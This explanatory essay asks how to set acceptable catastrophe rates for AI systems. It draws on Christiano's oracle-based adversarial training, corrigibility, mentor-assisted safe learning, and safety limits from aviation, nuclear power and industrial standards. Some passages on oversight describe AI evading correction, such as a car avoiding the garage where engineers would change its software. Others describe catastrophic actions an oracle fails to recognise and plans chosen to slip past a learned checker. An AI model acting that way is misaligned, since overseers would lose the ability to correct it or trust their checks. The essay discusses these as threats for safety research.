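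Another reader replied that the agent needs some slack of this kind. If it had to prevent every catastrophe, it would have an incentive to spend much of its effort predicting disasters and building up the means to stop them, leaving less for its real task. The oracle therefore has to decide when an agent is accountable for a catastrophe, and the post gives no rule for this.

The missing rule affects any failure rate that an assessor sets. Suppose a fleet of cars kills ten people in a billion miles, and an oracle attributes two of the deaths to the cars' decisions. The rate per billion miles is ten if the requirement covers deaths, but two if it covers only catastrophic decisions, so a manufacturer could meet or miss a limit of five depending on the definition. A requirement has to state which count it uses, because the narrower one is a better guide to what training can fix, while the broader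 one is closer to the harm the public faces.

The method also depends on the oracle's judgement. Christiano accepts that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a human judge. He therefore wants the oracle for such a system to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. The team would also need a solution to what he calls informed oversight, the problem of judging an action when the system may know things about it that the judge doesn't. Without a solution, the hardening loop could end with a policy that still takes catastrophic actions, but only ones the oracle doesn't recognise as catastrophic. A longer search wouldn't help, because the oracle would still approve the transcripts of those actions.

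### Corrigible agents, and two kinds of failure

Developers may not need to train against catastrophes at all. A *corrigible* agent accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including a change of goal or a shutdown. The reader who questioned whether a safe policy exists also suggested that even a corrigible agent with low capability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice. If guarantees against catastrophe are too hard or too expensive, developers could aim only for corrigibility.

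In a 2018 post, Christiano argued for worst-case guarantees. A powerful system that fails catastrophically could quickly cause irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training inputs isn't enough. Developers also need to know that when the system fails, on a new kind of input or by rare bad luck, it will never fail too badly. Another reader applied this argument to corrigibility. An agent might accept correction in every situation that came up in training, then pursue some unintended goal after deployment, so developers would need worst-case training to produce an agent that really is corrigible. The reader who had raised the objection agreed.

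The 2018 post also narrows the goal by separating failures of competence from failures of purpose:

- In a *benign failure*, the system meets a new situation, doesn't know how to handle it and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it.
- In a *malign failure*, the system remains competent but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended.

Christiano distinguishes benign failures from malign ones. A failure is benign if a car skids off the road because it was never trained on snow, even if its passengers die, and malign if the car skilfully avoids the garage where engineers would have changed its software. Christiano considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He thinks malign failures are less likely and potentially avoidable even in the worst case, but he also considers the difficulty of worst-case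 performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might prove impossible.

Christiano is optimistic partly because gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data. Any part of the model that could carry out a competent plan must therefore already do something during training, and researchers who study the model's internal workings might find that part before it does harm. A benign failure doesn't require such a part, so researchers may find no sign of it.

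Christiano admitted that the boundary between a failure of competence and a failure of purpose isn't always sharp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the system will skilfully pursue something the person doesn't want, so a small failure of competence becomes a failure of purpose. He hoped that developers could sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour, but he called this hope highly speculative.

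Most assessors can't restrict themselves to malign failures. In 2018, Christiano was concerned with threats to humanity's future, and he expected benign failures to threaten it only in combination with some other danger. But a hospital overdose is just as lethal if the dosing system simply misread a chart. The speeding car in Christiano's 2016 post may also have been incompetent rather than malign. With a guarantee against malign failure, an assessor would still have to set and check a limit on catastrophes from other causes.

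Work on corrigibility has since produced some formal results. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the agent's objective into five parts: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower part can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves exact corrigibility for a single-round off-switch game. He then extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, allowing for small errors in planning and in what each part has learned. He measures the learning error as a mean squared error, and a model can have a very small average error while still being badly wrong on a rare input. The problem that Christiano raised in 2018 would therefore remain for any developer who had to measure that error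 on a limited set of examples.

### Asking for help while acting

Christiano's agent cannot consult its oracle in the real world. One reader of his post proposed, as a partial substitute, that the agent learn to predict the oracle's verdicts and check its prediction before acting. Among the plans that pass, it would choose one whose small variations also pass. This would rule out a plan to drift between two pedestrians, which works only if everything goes exactly right. But the predictor is another learned model that would also fail on rare occasions, and the agent would in effect be searching for plans that get past it.

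Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent consult a mentor during use, as a dosing system might consult a supervising doctor. In their 2024 paper, the agent never learns how risky its own actions were, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* rounds minus the agent's own chance.

The paper proves that an agent that rarely asks for help may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. In the paper's construction, with its constant *L* set to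 1, each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. But about 450,000 wrong actions leave the agent with roughly a 1-in-77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

For the regret and the rate of questions to fall towards zero instead, the paper needs conditions that rule out such a world:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows, and which is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes.
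- For some of these classes, the inputs must also be spread out rather than chosen one by one by an opponent.
- Similar inputs must call for similar actions in a precise sense: using the mentor's action for one input on another adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between them.

The algorithm follows an ordinary online learner when an input is close to one the mentor has already answered with the same action, and asks for help otherwise. The ordinary learner keeps mistakes few, and the questions keep each mistake cheap, since the agent acts alone only on familiar inputs. The total regret is then at most proportional to

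*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)) log *T*

where *n* is the number of dimensions, roughly the number of separate measurements that describe an input. It may seem odd that a longer run should carry less total risk. The explanation is that the algorithm knows *T* in advance and, for a longer run, applies a stricter test of what counts as familiar.

This bound falls slowly, which matters for a practical requirement. Leaving aside the logarithm, cutting it by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many rounds when *n* = 1 and 10²¹ times as many when *n* = 10, and a patient's record contains far more than ten measurements. The theorem shows that the extra risk can approach zero, but it doesn't help an assessor who needs a risk of one in a million by a certain date. The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor, so Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a use if no nearly always safe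 mentor exists for it.

The two models suit different tasks. Christiano's requires a good simulator and a judge who can recognise a catastrophe in a transcript, but nobody has to be available to help afterwards. The mentor model requires no simulator or prior training, but an expert must know the right action and be able to supply it in time. A surgeon supervising a robot can often do this. A passenger in a car at 65 miles per hour may not have time, and Christiano excluded the oracle from real episodes for that reason.

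The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent can do without being useful. It left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar conditions. They split the agent's shortfall in reward, compared with the mentor, into a part due to worse actions and a part due to ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. They show that the total shortfall over *T* steps is at most *T* + 1 times the agent's regret on avoiding catastrophe. An algorithm guaranteed to make that regret vanish must therefore also come close to the mentor's average reward.

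Plaut and colleagues state that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem, and it assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. The number of questions the agent asks grows almost as fast as the number of steps. With ten dimensions and all constants set to 1, the bound allows the agent to ask on 53% of its steps in a run of a million steps, and on 39% in a run of a billion. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could reduce the number of questions considerably, since their agent starts with no knowledge.

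*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, who may be expensive or unavailable. The agent can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar, and its average regret per round still falls towards zero if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. That condition often fails in real use because the distribution shifts. Declining must also be safe, as it is when a program that reads X-rays leaves a strange image for a radiologist. A car on a motorway has no comparable way to decline.

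## Setting an acceptable failure rate: how established industries do it

Christiano's model doesn't determine how small the chance of a catastrophe must be. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have had to choose such numbers for decades. They begin with a harm and work down to a failure rate for a piece of equipment, roughly as follows:

1. Name the harm, such as an accident that kills a member of the public.
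2. Choose how often that harm is tolerable across the whole activity.
3. Divide by the exposure to get a rate per hour, per year or per *demand* (an occasion on which the equipment has to work).
4. Divide again by the number of separate ways the harm can arise, so that each has its own limit.

Suppose a railway with 500 automatic level crossings decides that it can tolerate one fatal collision in 100 years because a barrier failed to close. Each barrier closes 40 times a day, which makes 730 million closings in that century. If one barrier failure in 100 leads to a death, the limit is one failure in 7.3 million closings. If a barrier can fail in five ways, dividing the limit equally allows each of them once in 36.5 million closings. The railway counted the closings, but it chose the 100-year target and divided the limit equally for convenience. The derivations that regulators use also combine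 measured quantities with choices like these.

### Civil aviation: one in a billion flight hours

The best-known limit of this kind is the civil aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its origin in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for the makers of large aircraft. It began with the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s:

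- The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
- It roughly estimated that problems with aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents. It therefore wanted severe accidents from all of a new aircraft's systems together to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
- It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹.

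The last step was a shortcut, because the Concorde standard had set only the total of 10⁻⁷, and engineers had to analyse every system numerically and add up the results before they could tell whether an aircraft met it. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators that preceded the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), give the same derivation in their own *System Design and Analysis* and acknowledge that they assume the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each exactly at the 10⁻⁹ limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, as many as all causes together in the original estimate. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas, although an air taxi may have a very different number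 of ways to fail.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. A new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardises the criteria for aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines. The FAA's accompanying 2024 guidance sorts "failure conditions" into five classes, which the FAA has harmonised with EASA's equivalent, AMC 25.1309.

| Class | Typical effect | Required frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
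|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
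| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

From minor upwards, each class has a limit 100 times lower than the one before. For example, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes guidance that the instrument showing pilots whether the aircraft is level should have an "Extremely Remote" chance of giving a dangerously wrong reading without a warning. It generally counts an error of more than 5° in pitch or 10° in roll as dangerous. Aviation regulators define "catastrophic" by the number of deaths and attach a permitted rate to it, so the term differs from Christiano's "catastrophe".

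Whether a system meets the limit can also depend on the length of the flight. Engineers normally calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the probability for a typical flight by the flight's length. Suppose two aircraft have the same landing system, with a five-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure on each landing. If one aircraft makes ten-hour flights, the average is 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. If the other makes one-hour flights, the average is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds the limit even with the factor of three that the FAA allows for "on the order of".

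The FAA requires more than a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with rare exceptions, and it treats any set of failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. It won't accept the calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. These extra requirements matter because the calculation leaves out software errors and human mistakes. The JAA explain that their method doesn't directly apply to software, since nobody can feasibly estimate how many errors remain in a program after testing, or of what kinds. Manufacturers instead follow stricter development procedures for software whose failure would do more harm. The FAA likewise considers it infeasible at present to put probabilities on mistakes by crews and maintenance staff. The figure of 10⁻⁹ therefore applies mainly to faults in physical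 parts, whose failure rates engineers know from long use. Whether anyone could demonstrate such a rate for a learned model is a separate problem.

The FAA defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. If a type flies 100 million hours, a failure exactly at the numerical limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring, which roughly fits the definition. But 100 such failures would cause about ten accidents on average. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It keeps them because aircraft built using fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical limits together have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports using all three together, but it doesn't show how much of the safety is due to the numerical limits.

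### Nuclear power: from health risks to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from the risk to people who live near a reactor. According to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators had no way to quantify the safety of the most common type of reactor until a 1975 study. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to demands that the NRC explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

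The NRC's final policy, adopted in 1986, has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
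- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first objective allows the plant to add an annual risk of one in two million. To check this directly, an analyst has to estimate what could damage the reactor, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and who would be there. The NRC therefore also uses engineering figures that depend less on the site. One benchmark is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The NRC's 1986 policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

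The core damage figure has more to do with the size of the industry than with the health objectives. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed the same limit in 1981 so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. With 200 reactors, a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor per year gives an average of one such accident every 50 years. The NRC dropped the figure from its 1986 policy and brought it back in 1990 as a subsidiary benchmark.

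The large-release figure caused more trouble, because nobody could agree what counted as large. The NRC's staff concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with the limit of one in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. The NRC stopped trying to define a large release. For existing reactors, the staff used the core damage benchmark and a 10% limit on the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged. Together these allow one containment failure in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the abandoned limit on large releases. An engineering limit can thus differ greatly from the limit on harm it is meant to represent, so whoever uses one should occasionally calculate how much harm it allows.

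These goals have less legal force than their precision suggests. The NRC uses them to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards for individual plants. The 1983 version of the policy excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk.

### British limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

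A fixed limit gives a manufacturer no reason to continue once its product meets it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) deals with this by setting two limits and imposing a duty between them. As Burnup and Smith describe it, risk falls into an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a middle region where it is tolerable only if the operator has made it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). HSE defined the three regions for nuclear power stations and, as its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* recounts, developed the idea for industry in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. The limits are annual risks of death for one person:

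- Above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below one in a million, for either group, it is broadly acceptable.
- Between these limits, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

"Reasonably practicable" means that the operator must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose 100 workers each face a one-in-10,000 risk of death a year from a machine, and a guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £200,000. The operator clearly has to install it if it costs £100,000, and probably also if it costs £300,000, which is more than the guard is worth but not grossly more. It could refuse to pay £10 million.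 The operator and the regulator may well disagree about costs between £300,000 and £10 million.

The NRC once took nearly the opposite approach. Under its 1983 trial policy, cost-benefit analysis was to stop once a plant had met all the numerical objectives. This made the requirement more predictable, because a manufacturer could know in advance when its work would be finished. The British duty becomes stricter as precautions become cheaper, so an assessor can't settle it permanently. But it obliges operators to adopt cheap improvements that a fixed limit would let them ignore.

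One industry's limits do not automatically apply to another. HSE noted in its nuclear guidance that other industries need not meet precisely the same limits, because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others. The limits also cover a person's total risk from all of a site's hazards, so an operator with ten hazards has to divide that total among them before setting a requirement for any one, as the aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 failures.

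### Safety integrity levels: per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets out how to turn a tolerable risk into a reliability requirement for a piece of equipment. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, each level specifies a range for the probability of dangerous failure per demand. For equipment that acts more often or continuously, such as a gas burner controller, each level specifies a range for the rate of dangerous failure per hour.

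| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Average rate of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The figures in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). The two scales therefore allow a similar number of accidents when there is about one demand a year.

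Suppose a chemical works wants to keep the risk of killing its nearest neighbour below one in 100,000 a year, a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the public. It has ten hazards, so each may contribute one in a million. One hazard is excess pressure in a vessel, which occurs about once in 20 years. Without protection, each occurrence would have a one-in-ten chance of killing the neighbour, giving an annual risk of one in 200. An emergency valve can reduce that to one in a million if it fails at most once in 5,000 demands, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the works needs a valve system that meets SIL 3.

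The same figure would be very poor as an hourly rate. A burner controller with 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour would have nearly two a year, which is too many even for SIL 1.

The standard doesn't set the tolerable risk, so the works had to supply its own figure of one in 100,000. A competitor that started from one in 10,000 could have bought a valve rated one level lower. For software, which doesn't wear out like a valve, a higher level mainly means stricter methods of design and checking, as in aviation, and nobody has to measure a failure rate for the code itself.

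### Why many deaths at once often face a stricter limit

HSE's limits for individuals don't distinguish between an accident that kills one person and one that kills 100. Many regulators want to make that distinction, and they usually do it with a *frequency-number curve*, or F-N curve. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve shows how often per year accidents kill *N* or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the figure by ten. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a site's curve should stay below it.

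HSE fixed one point on such a line by saying that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. When it estimated the risks from about 1,400 British sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, about 50 exceeded this limit.

The slope of the line through that point sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so 500 deaths may happen once in 50,000 years. This line is neutral because it allows accidents of every size to cause about the same average number of deaths a year. With a slope of −2, the accident must be 100 times rarer, so the limit for 500 deaths becomes once in 500,000 years. This stricter treatment of large accidents is *risk aversion*, and it can change whether a site passes. For example, a plant could have a fire that kills ten people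 once in 2,000 years and an explosion that kills 200 once in 50,000 years. The plant passes under the neutral line, which allows 200 deaths once in 20,000 years, but fails under the steeper line, which allows them only once in 80,000 years.

Even a small amount of aversion has a large effect. In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, proposed a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. The coefficient is an exponent, so one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 100¹·², or about 251, accidents with one death each. At about the same time, General Atomics, a reactor company, put forward two lines, the stricter of which went further than the committee's proposal. At a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the company's "balanced" line allowed accidents with 100 eventual cancer deaths, while the stricter line allowed 0.1 deaths, lower by a factor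 of 1,000.

Supporters of aversion point out that a disaster does more than kill the people in it. It can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, and the public may lose faith in a whole industry. In 1986 the NRC warned that severe core damage could erode public confidence in nuclear power, even apart from the effects on health. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* likewise lists public reaction to a major disaster, alongside the risk to each person, as something society may wish to control. A stricter limit on the largest accidents also leaves a margin for error in estimates of their frequency, which are the least reliable because few or no such accidents have happened.

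However, a death in a small accident is as great a loss to the victim and the family as a death in a disaster, and giving extra weight to disasters can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first would prevent two deaths in separate accidents. The second would remove a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100, which is one death on average. With an exponent of 1.2, the second measure scores 2.5 and the first scores 2, so the regulator chooses the second and, on average, one more person dies. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the wider damage from a disaster matters. A regulator who can estimate that damage would do better to count it directly than to include it in an exponent, because other people could then dispute the estimate.

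Regulators differ on whether the acceptable probability of an accident should fall faster than its death toll rises. The NRC's two numerical objectives limit the risk to individuals, so a reactor near a city and one near a village can both meet them, although an accident at the first could kill many more people. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter than its limit for hazardous ones. If a hazardous failure kills one person and a catastrophic one kills 100, the two limits allow the same average number of deaths. The catastrophic limit is much stricter than this proportion requires when the failure kills two people, but no stricter when it kills 300, because the same 10⁻⁹ applies to every aircraft however many seats it has.

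### What is measured and what is chosen

Each of these requirements combines data with assumptions that somebody made for convenience and with judgements about how much risk people should bear.

| Requirement | Measured or estimated | Convention | Political choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Severe accidents per hour, and the share that systems cause | 100 failures with equal shares | New aircraft need only be as safe as the existing record |
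| US nuclear: 0.1% of other risks | Deaths from accidents and from cancer | Distances of one mile and ten miles | The figure of 0.1% |
| British limits | Risks that workers and the public already face | Limits rounded to powers of ten | How much more risk a worker may bear than a neighbour, and what cost is "gross" |
| IEC 61508 levels | How often demands arise and parts fail | Four levels, each covering a factor of ten | The tolerable risk, which the user has to supply |

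The aviation figure rests partly on a measured accident rate that is now old. If regulators repeated the derivation with a severe accident rate of one in ten million hours, they would get 10⁻¹⁰, but the FAA has kept the values from the Concorde programme. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different reason for accepting one fatal accident per million hours. A person who lives to 100 lives about 876,000 hours, so someone who spent that whole life in the air could expect roughly one fatal accident. This makes the number easier to grasp, but it doesn't explain why a passenger should accept it.

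Conventions can also conflict within one industry. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension for mid-air collisions between aircraft en route. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a guide for air navigation projects, checks such targets against all accident types and phases of flight and finds many gaps and inconsistencies. It therefore proposes deriving a consistent set from accident data.

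Better data would not settle the political part. The NRC's advisory committee called setting safety criteria a "predominantly social and political task", and the proposals of the early 1980s support this view. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested that the risk to people living beside a reactor should be at most one death a year per 10,000 people, because people accept risks of that size in everyday life. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed one in 100,000. The NRC's 0.1% rule, in the example above, gives one in two million for prompt deaths. All three had access to much the same accident statistics, but their limits differed by a factor of up to 200.

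## Choosing a target for an AI system

AI systems often take over work that people already do, so an assessor can compare a driverless car with human drivers, or a diagnostic program with doctors. A *relative target* requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent person doing the same work. An *absolute target* sets a maximum failure rate, or a maximum amount of harm per year, regardless of how well people do the work, so a system can meet one target and miss the other.

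### At least as safe as a person

The best argument for a relative target is that people keep dying while everyone waits for a better machine. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimate how many lives are at stake with driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model, which projects deaths on American roads under 500 scenarios. The scenarios vary in how fast buyers switch to driverless cars, how fast the cars improve, how the cars change the amount people drive, and whether ordinary cars become safer too.

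In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80% of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. Buyers adopt these cars faster, so they cover 80% of all miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saves more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them. This is partly because the cars are in use sooner, and partly because they learn from the miles they drive and so improve faster once many people own one.

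Later safety gains can outweigh early deaths here because a developer can correct a fault after a crash. The result doesn't apply to a system whose first serious failure could kill millions.

Kalra herself doesn't recommend releasing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and puts the right answer somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. The two scenarios give a rough idea of how likely the backlash would have to be. Suppose it would remove driverless cars for good before they had saved anyone. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of this exceeded about 47%, because 53% of 1.1 million is roughly 580,000. (Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the study.)

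A relative target also has to specify which person the machine must match. The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers as well as careful ones. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles but cause only half of all deaths. Their death rate per mile is then 56% of the average, so a car that is 10% safer than average is still 62% more dangerous than a careful driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter comparison, requiring its safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

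### When a fixed limit is the better choice

Matching people's average record may not be enough, because copies of one model share its errors. Ten thousand cars with the same software might all misread the same road sign on the same morning, which ten thousand human drivers won't do.

A relative target also lets total harm grow with use. If an AI adviser is as safe per consultation as a human one but so cheap that people consult it 20 times as often, bad advice will kill 20 times as many people. This is no objection if the benefits grow just as fast, but many of the extra consultations may be unnecessary. A yearly budget for total harm would require the failure rate to fall as use grows.

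It can also be unclear who is responsible for a machine's error. A court can ask whether a driver who killed someone took care, but if an AI system kills someone, the blame may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built it into a product or the one that operated it. With a fixed limit on failures, each company can agree in advance to stay within a stated share of it, though the limit doesn't settle who is to blame.

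Public reaction is a weaker reason. RAND notes that people have little tolerance for mistakes made by machines, but a death caused by software is no worse than one caused by a person. A regulator who follows public feeling may accept more deaths overall. The reaction matters mainly for its consequences, such as the backlash that Kalra fears.

Relative targets have another weakness when the comparison is with other machines: if the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can rise unnoticed. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Developers of advanced AI increasingly reason in a similar way about *marginal risk*, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)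 reports that some developers compare a model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. A developer whose rule allows each model to be 5% riskier than the one before can double the risk in 15 releases while still following the rule.

For some harms, such as human extinction, no profession has an established rate to compare an AI system with, so the limit on the risk has to be an absolute number.

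### A triage tool with a budget of one death a year

Suppose a national health service runs a triage tool, a program that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and decides how urgently they need care. Patients use it 10 million times a year. An error, for this purpose, means giving too low a priority to someone who needs urgent care. The service will accept an average of one death a year from such errors, and its doctors estimate that each error has a 1% chance of killing the patient. The limit then follows from one division:

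tolerable error rate = deaths allowed per year ÷ (uses per year × chance that an error kills)

This gives 1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.01), or one error in 100,000 uses. At that rate, the tool would average 100 errors a year, one of them fatal.

Medical regulators already use similar quantities. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates safety in clinical trials, it considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient and how many patients are exposed.

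The answer changes in proportion to each assumption:

| Assumptions | Uses per year | Deaths allowed per year | Chance that an error kills | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 million | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ten times the use | 100 million | 1 | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Deadlier errors | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Less deadly errors | 10 million | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
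| Larger budget | 10 million | 10 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| More use, deadlier errors, smaller budget | 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 100 million |

The service can count the uses, and it chooses the budget. The chance that an error kills is the hardest to know, because doctors would have to follow up the patients whom the tool had wrongly reassured. Few errors will be fatal if a nurse rings every patient back within an hour, but the chance could be much higher than 1% if the tool mostly misses unusual heart attacks that nobody else would catch either.

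The budget is an average, so some years will exceed it. If errors are independent, a tool exactly at the limit will cause no deaths in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%, so two deaths in one year wouldn't prove that the tool had missed its target. If the service instead wanted a 99% chance of no deaths in any given year, it could allow only 0.01 deaths a year on average, and the tolerable rate would fall to one error in 10 million uses.

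The errors also may not be independent. Suppose a software update makes the tool overlook one kind of heart attack, and one patient in 1,000 has it. The tool handles about 27,000 patients a day, so it will miss about 27 heart attacks a day and reach the yearly limit of 100 errors in under four days. The service therefore needs a way to detect a sudden run of errors as well as a limit on the yearly total.

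The choice of unit can make the target look easier or harder. One error in 100,000 uses seems very strict, but the error is missing a patient who needs urgent care, and most patients don't need it. If 2% do, the tool sees 200,000 of them a year, and the target allows it to miss 100, or one in 2,000.

The relative target could give a different answer. Suppose nurses do this work now and make the same kind of error once in 20,000 calls, which causes 500 errors and five deaths a year. A tool that errs once in 50,000 uses would cause 200 errors and two deaths. It would be safer than the nurses but still exceed the budget, and if the service rejected it for that reason, three more people would die each year. Now suppose the nurses err only once in 500,000 calls, which causes one death every five years. A tool that exactly meets the budget would cause five times as many deaths.

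A service that sets a budget without checking its current record can therefore be too strict or too lenient. A budget alone makes most sense where the system adds a new risk instead of replacing an existing one, as it would if the triage tool started suggesting changes to medicines that patients now take without trouble.

### Borrowing a number from another industry

The service still has to justify a budget of one death a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators choose an acceptable level of risk and finds three main methods. Most regulators appear to copy a limit from another industry or country. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits.

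If each patient uses the triage tool once a year, a target of one death in 10 million uses gives each person an annual risk of one in 10 million. Copying the British regulators' threshold would give a looser target. They regard a risk as broadly acceptable below one in a million a year, which would allow the tool to cause ten deaths a year among 10 million patients.

Copying an existing limit on large accidents can't settle the target for an AI system, because those limits differ too much. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that allows a chance of one in a million a year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion, making it 100,000 times stricter.

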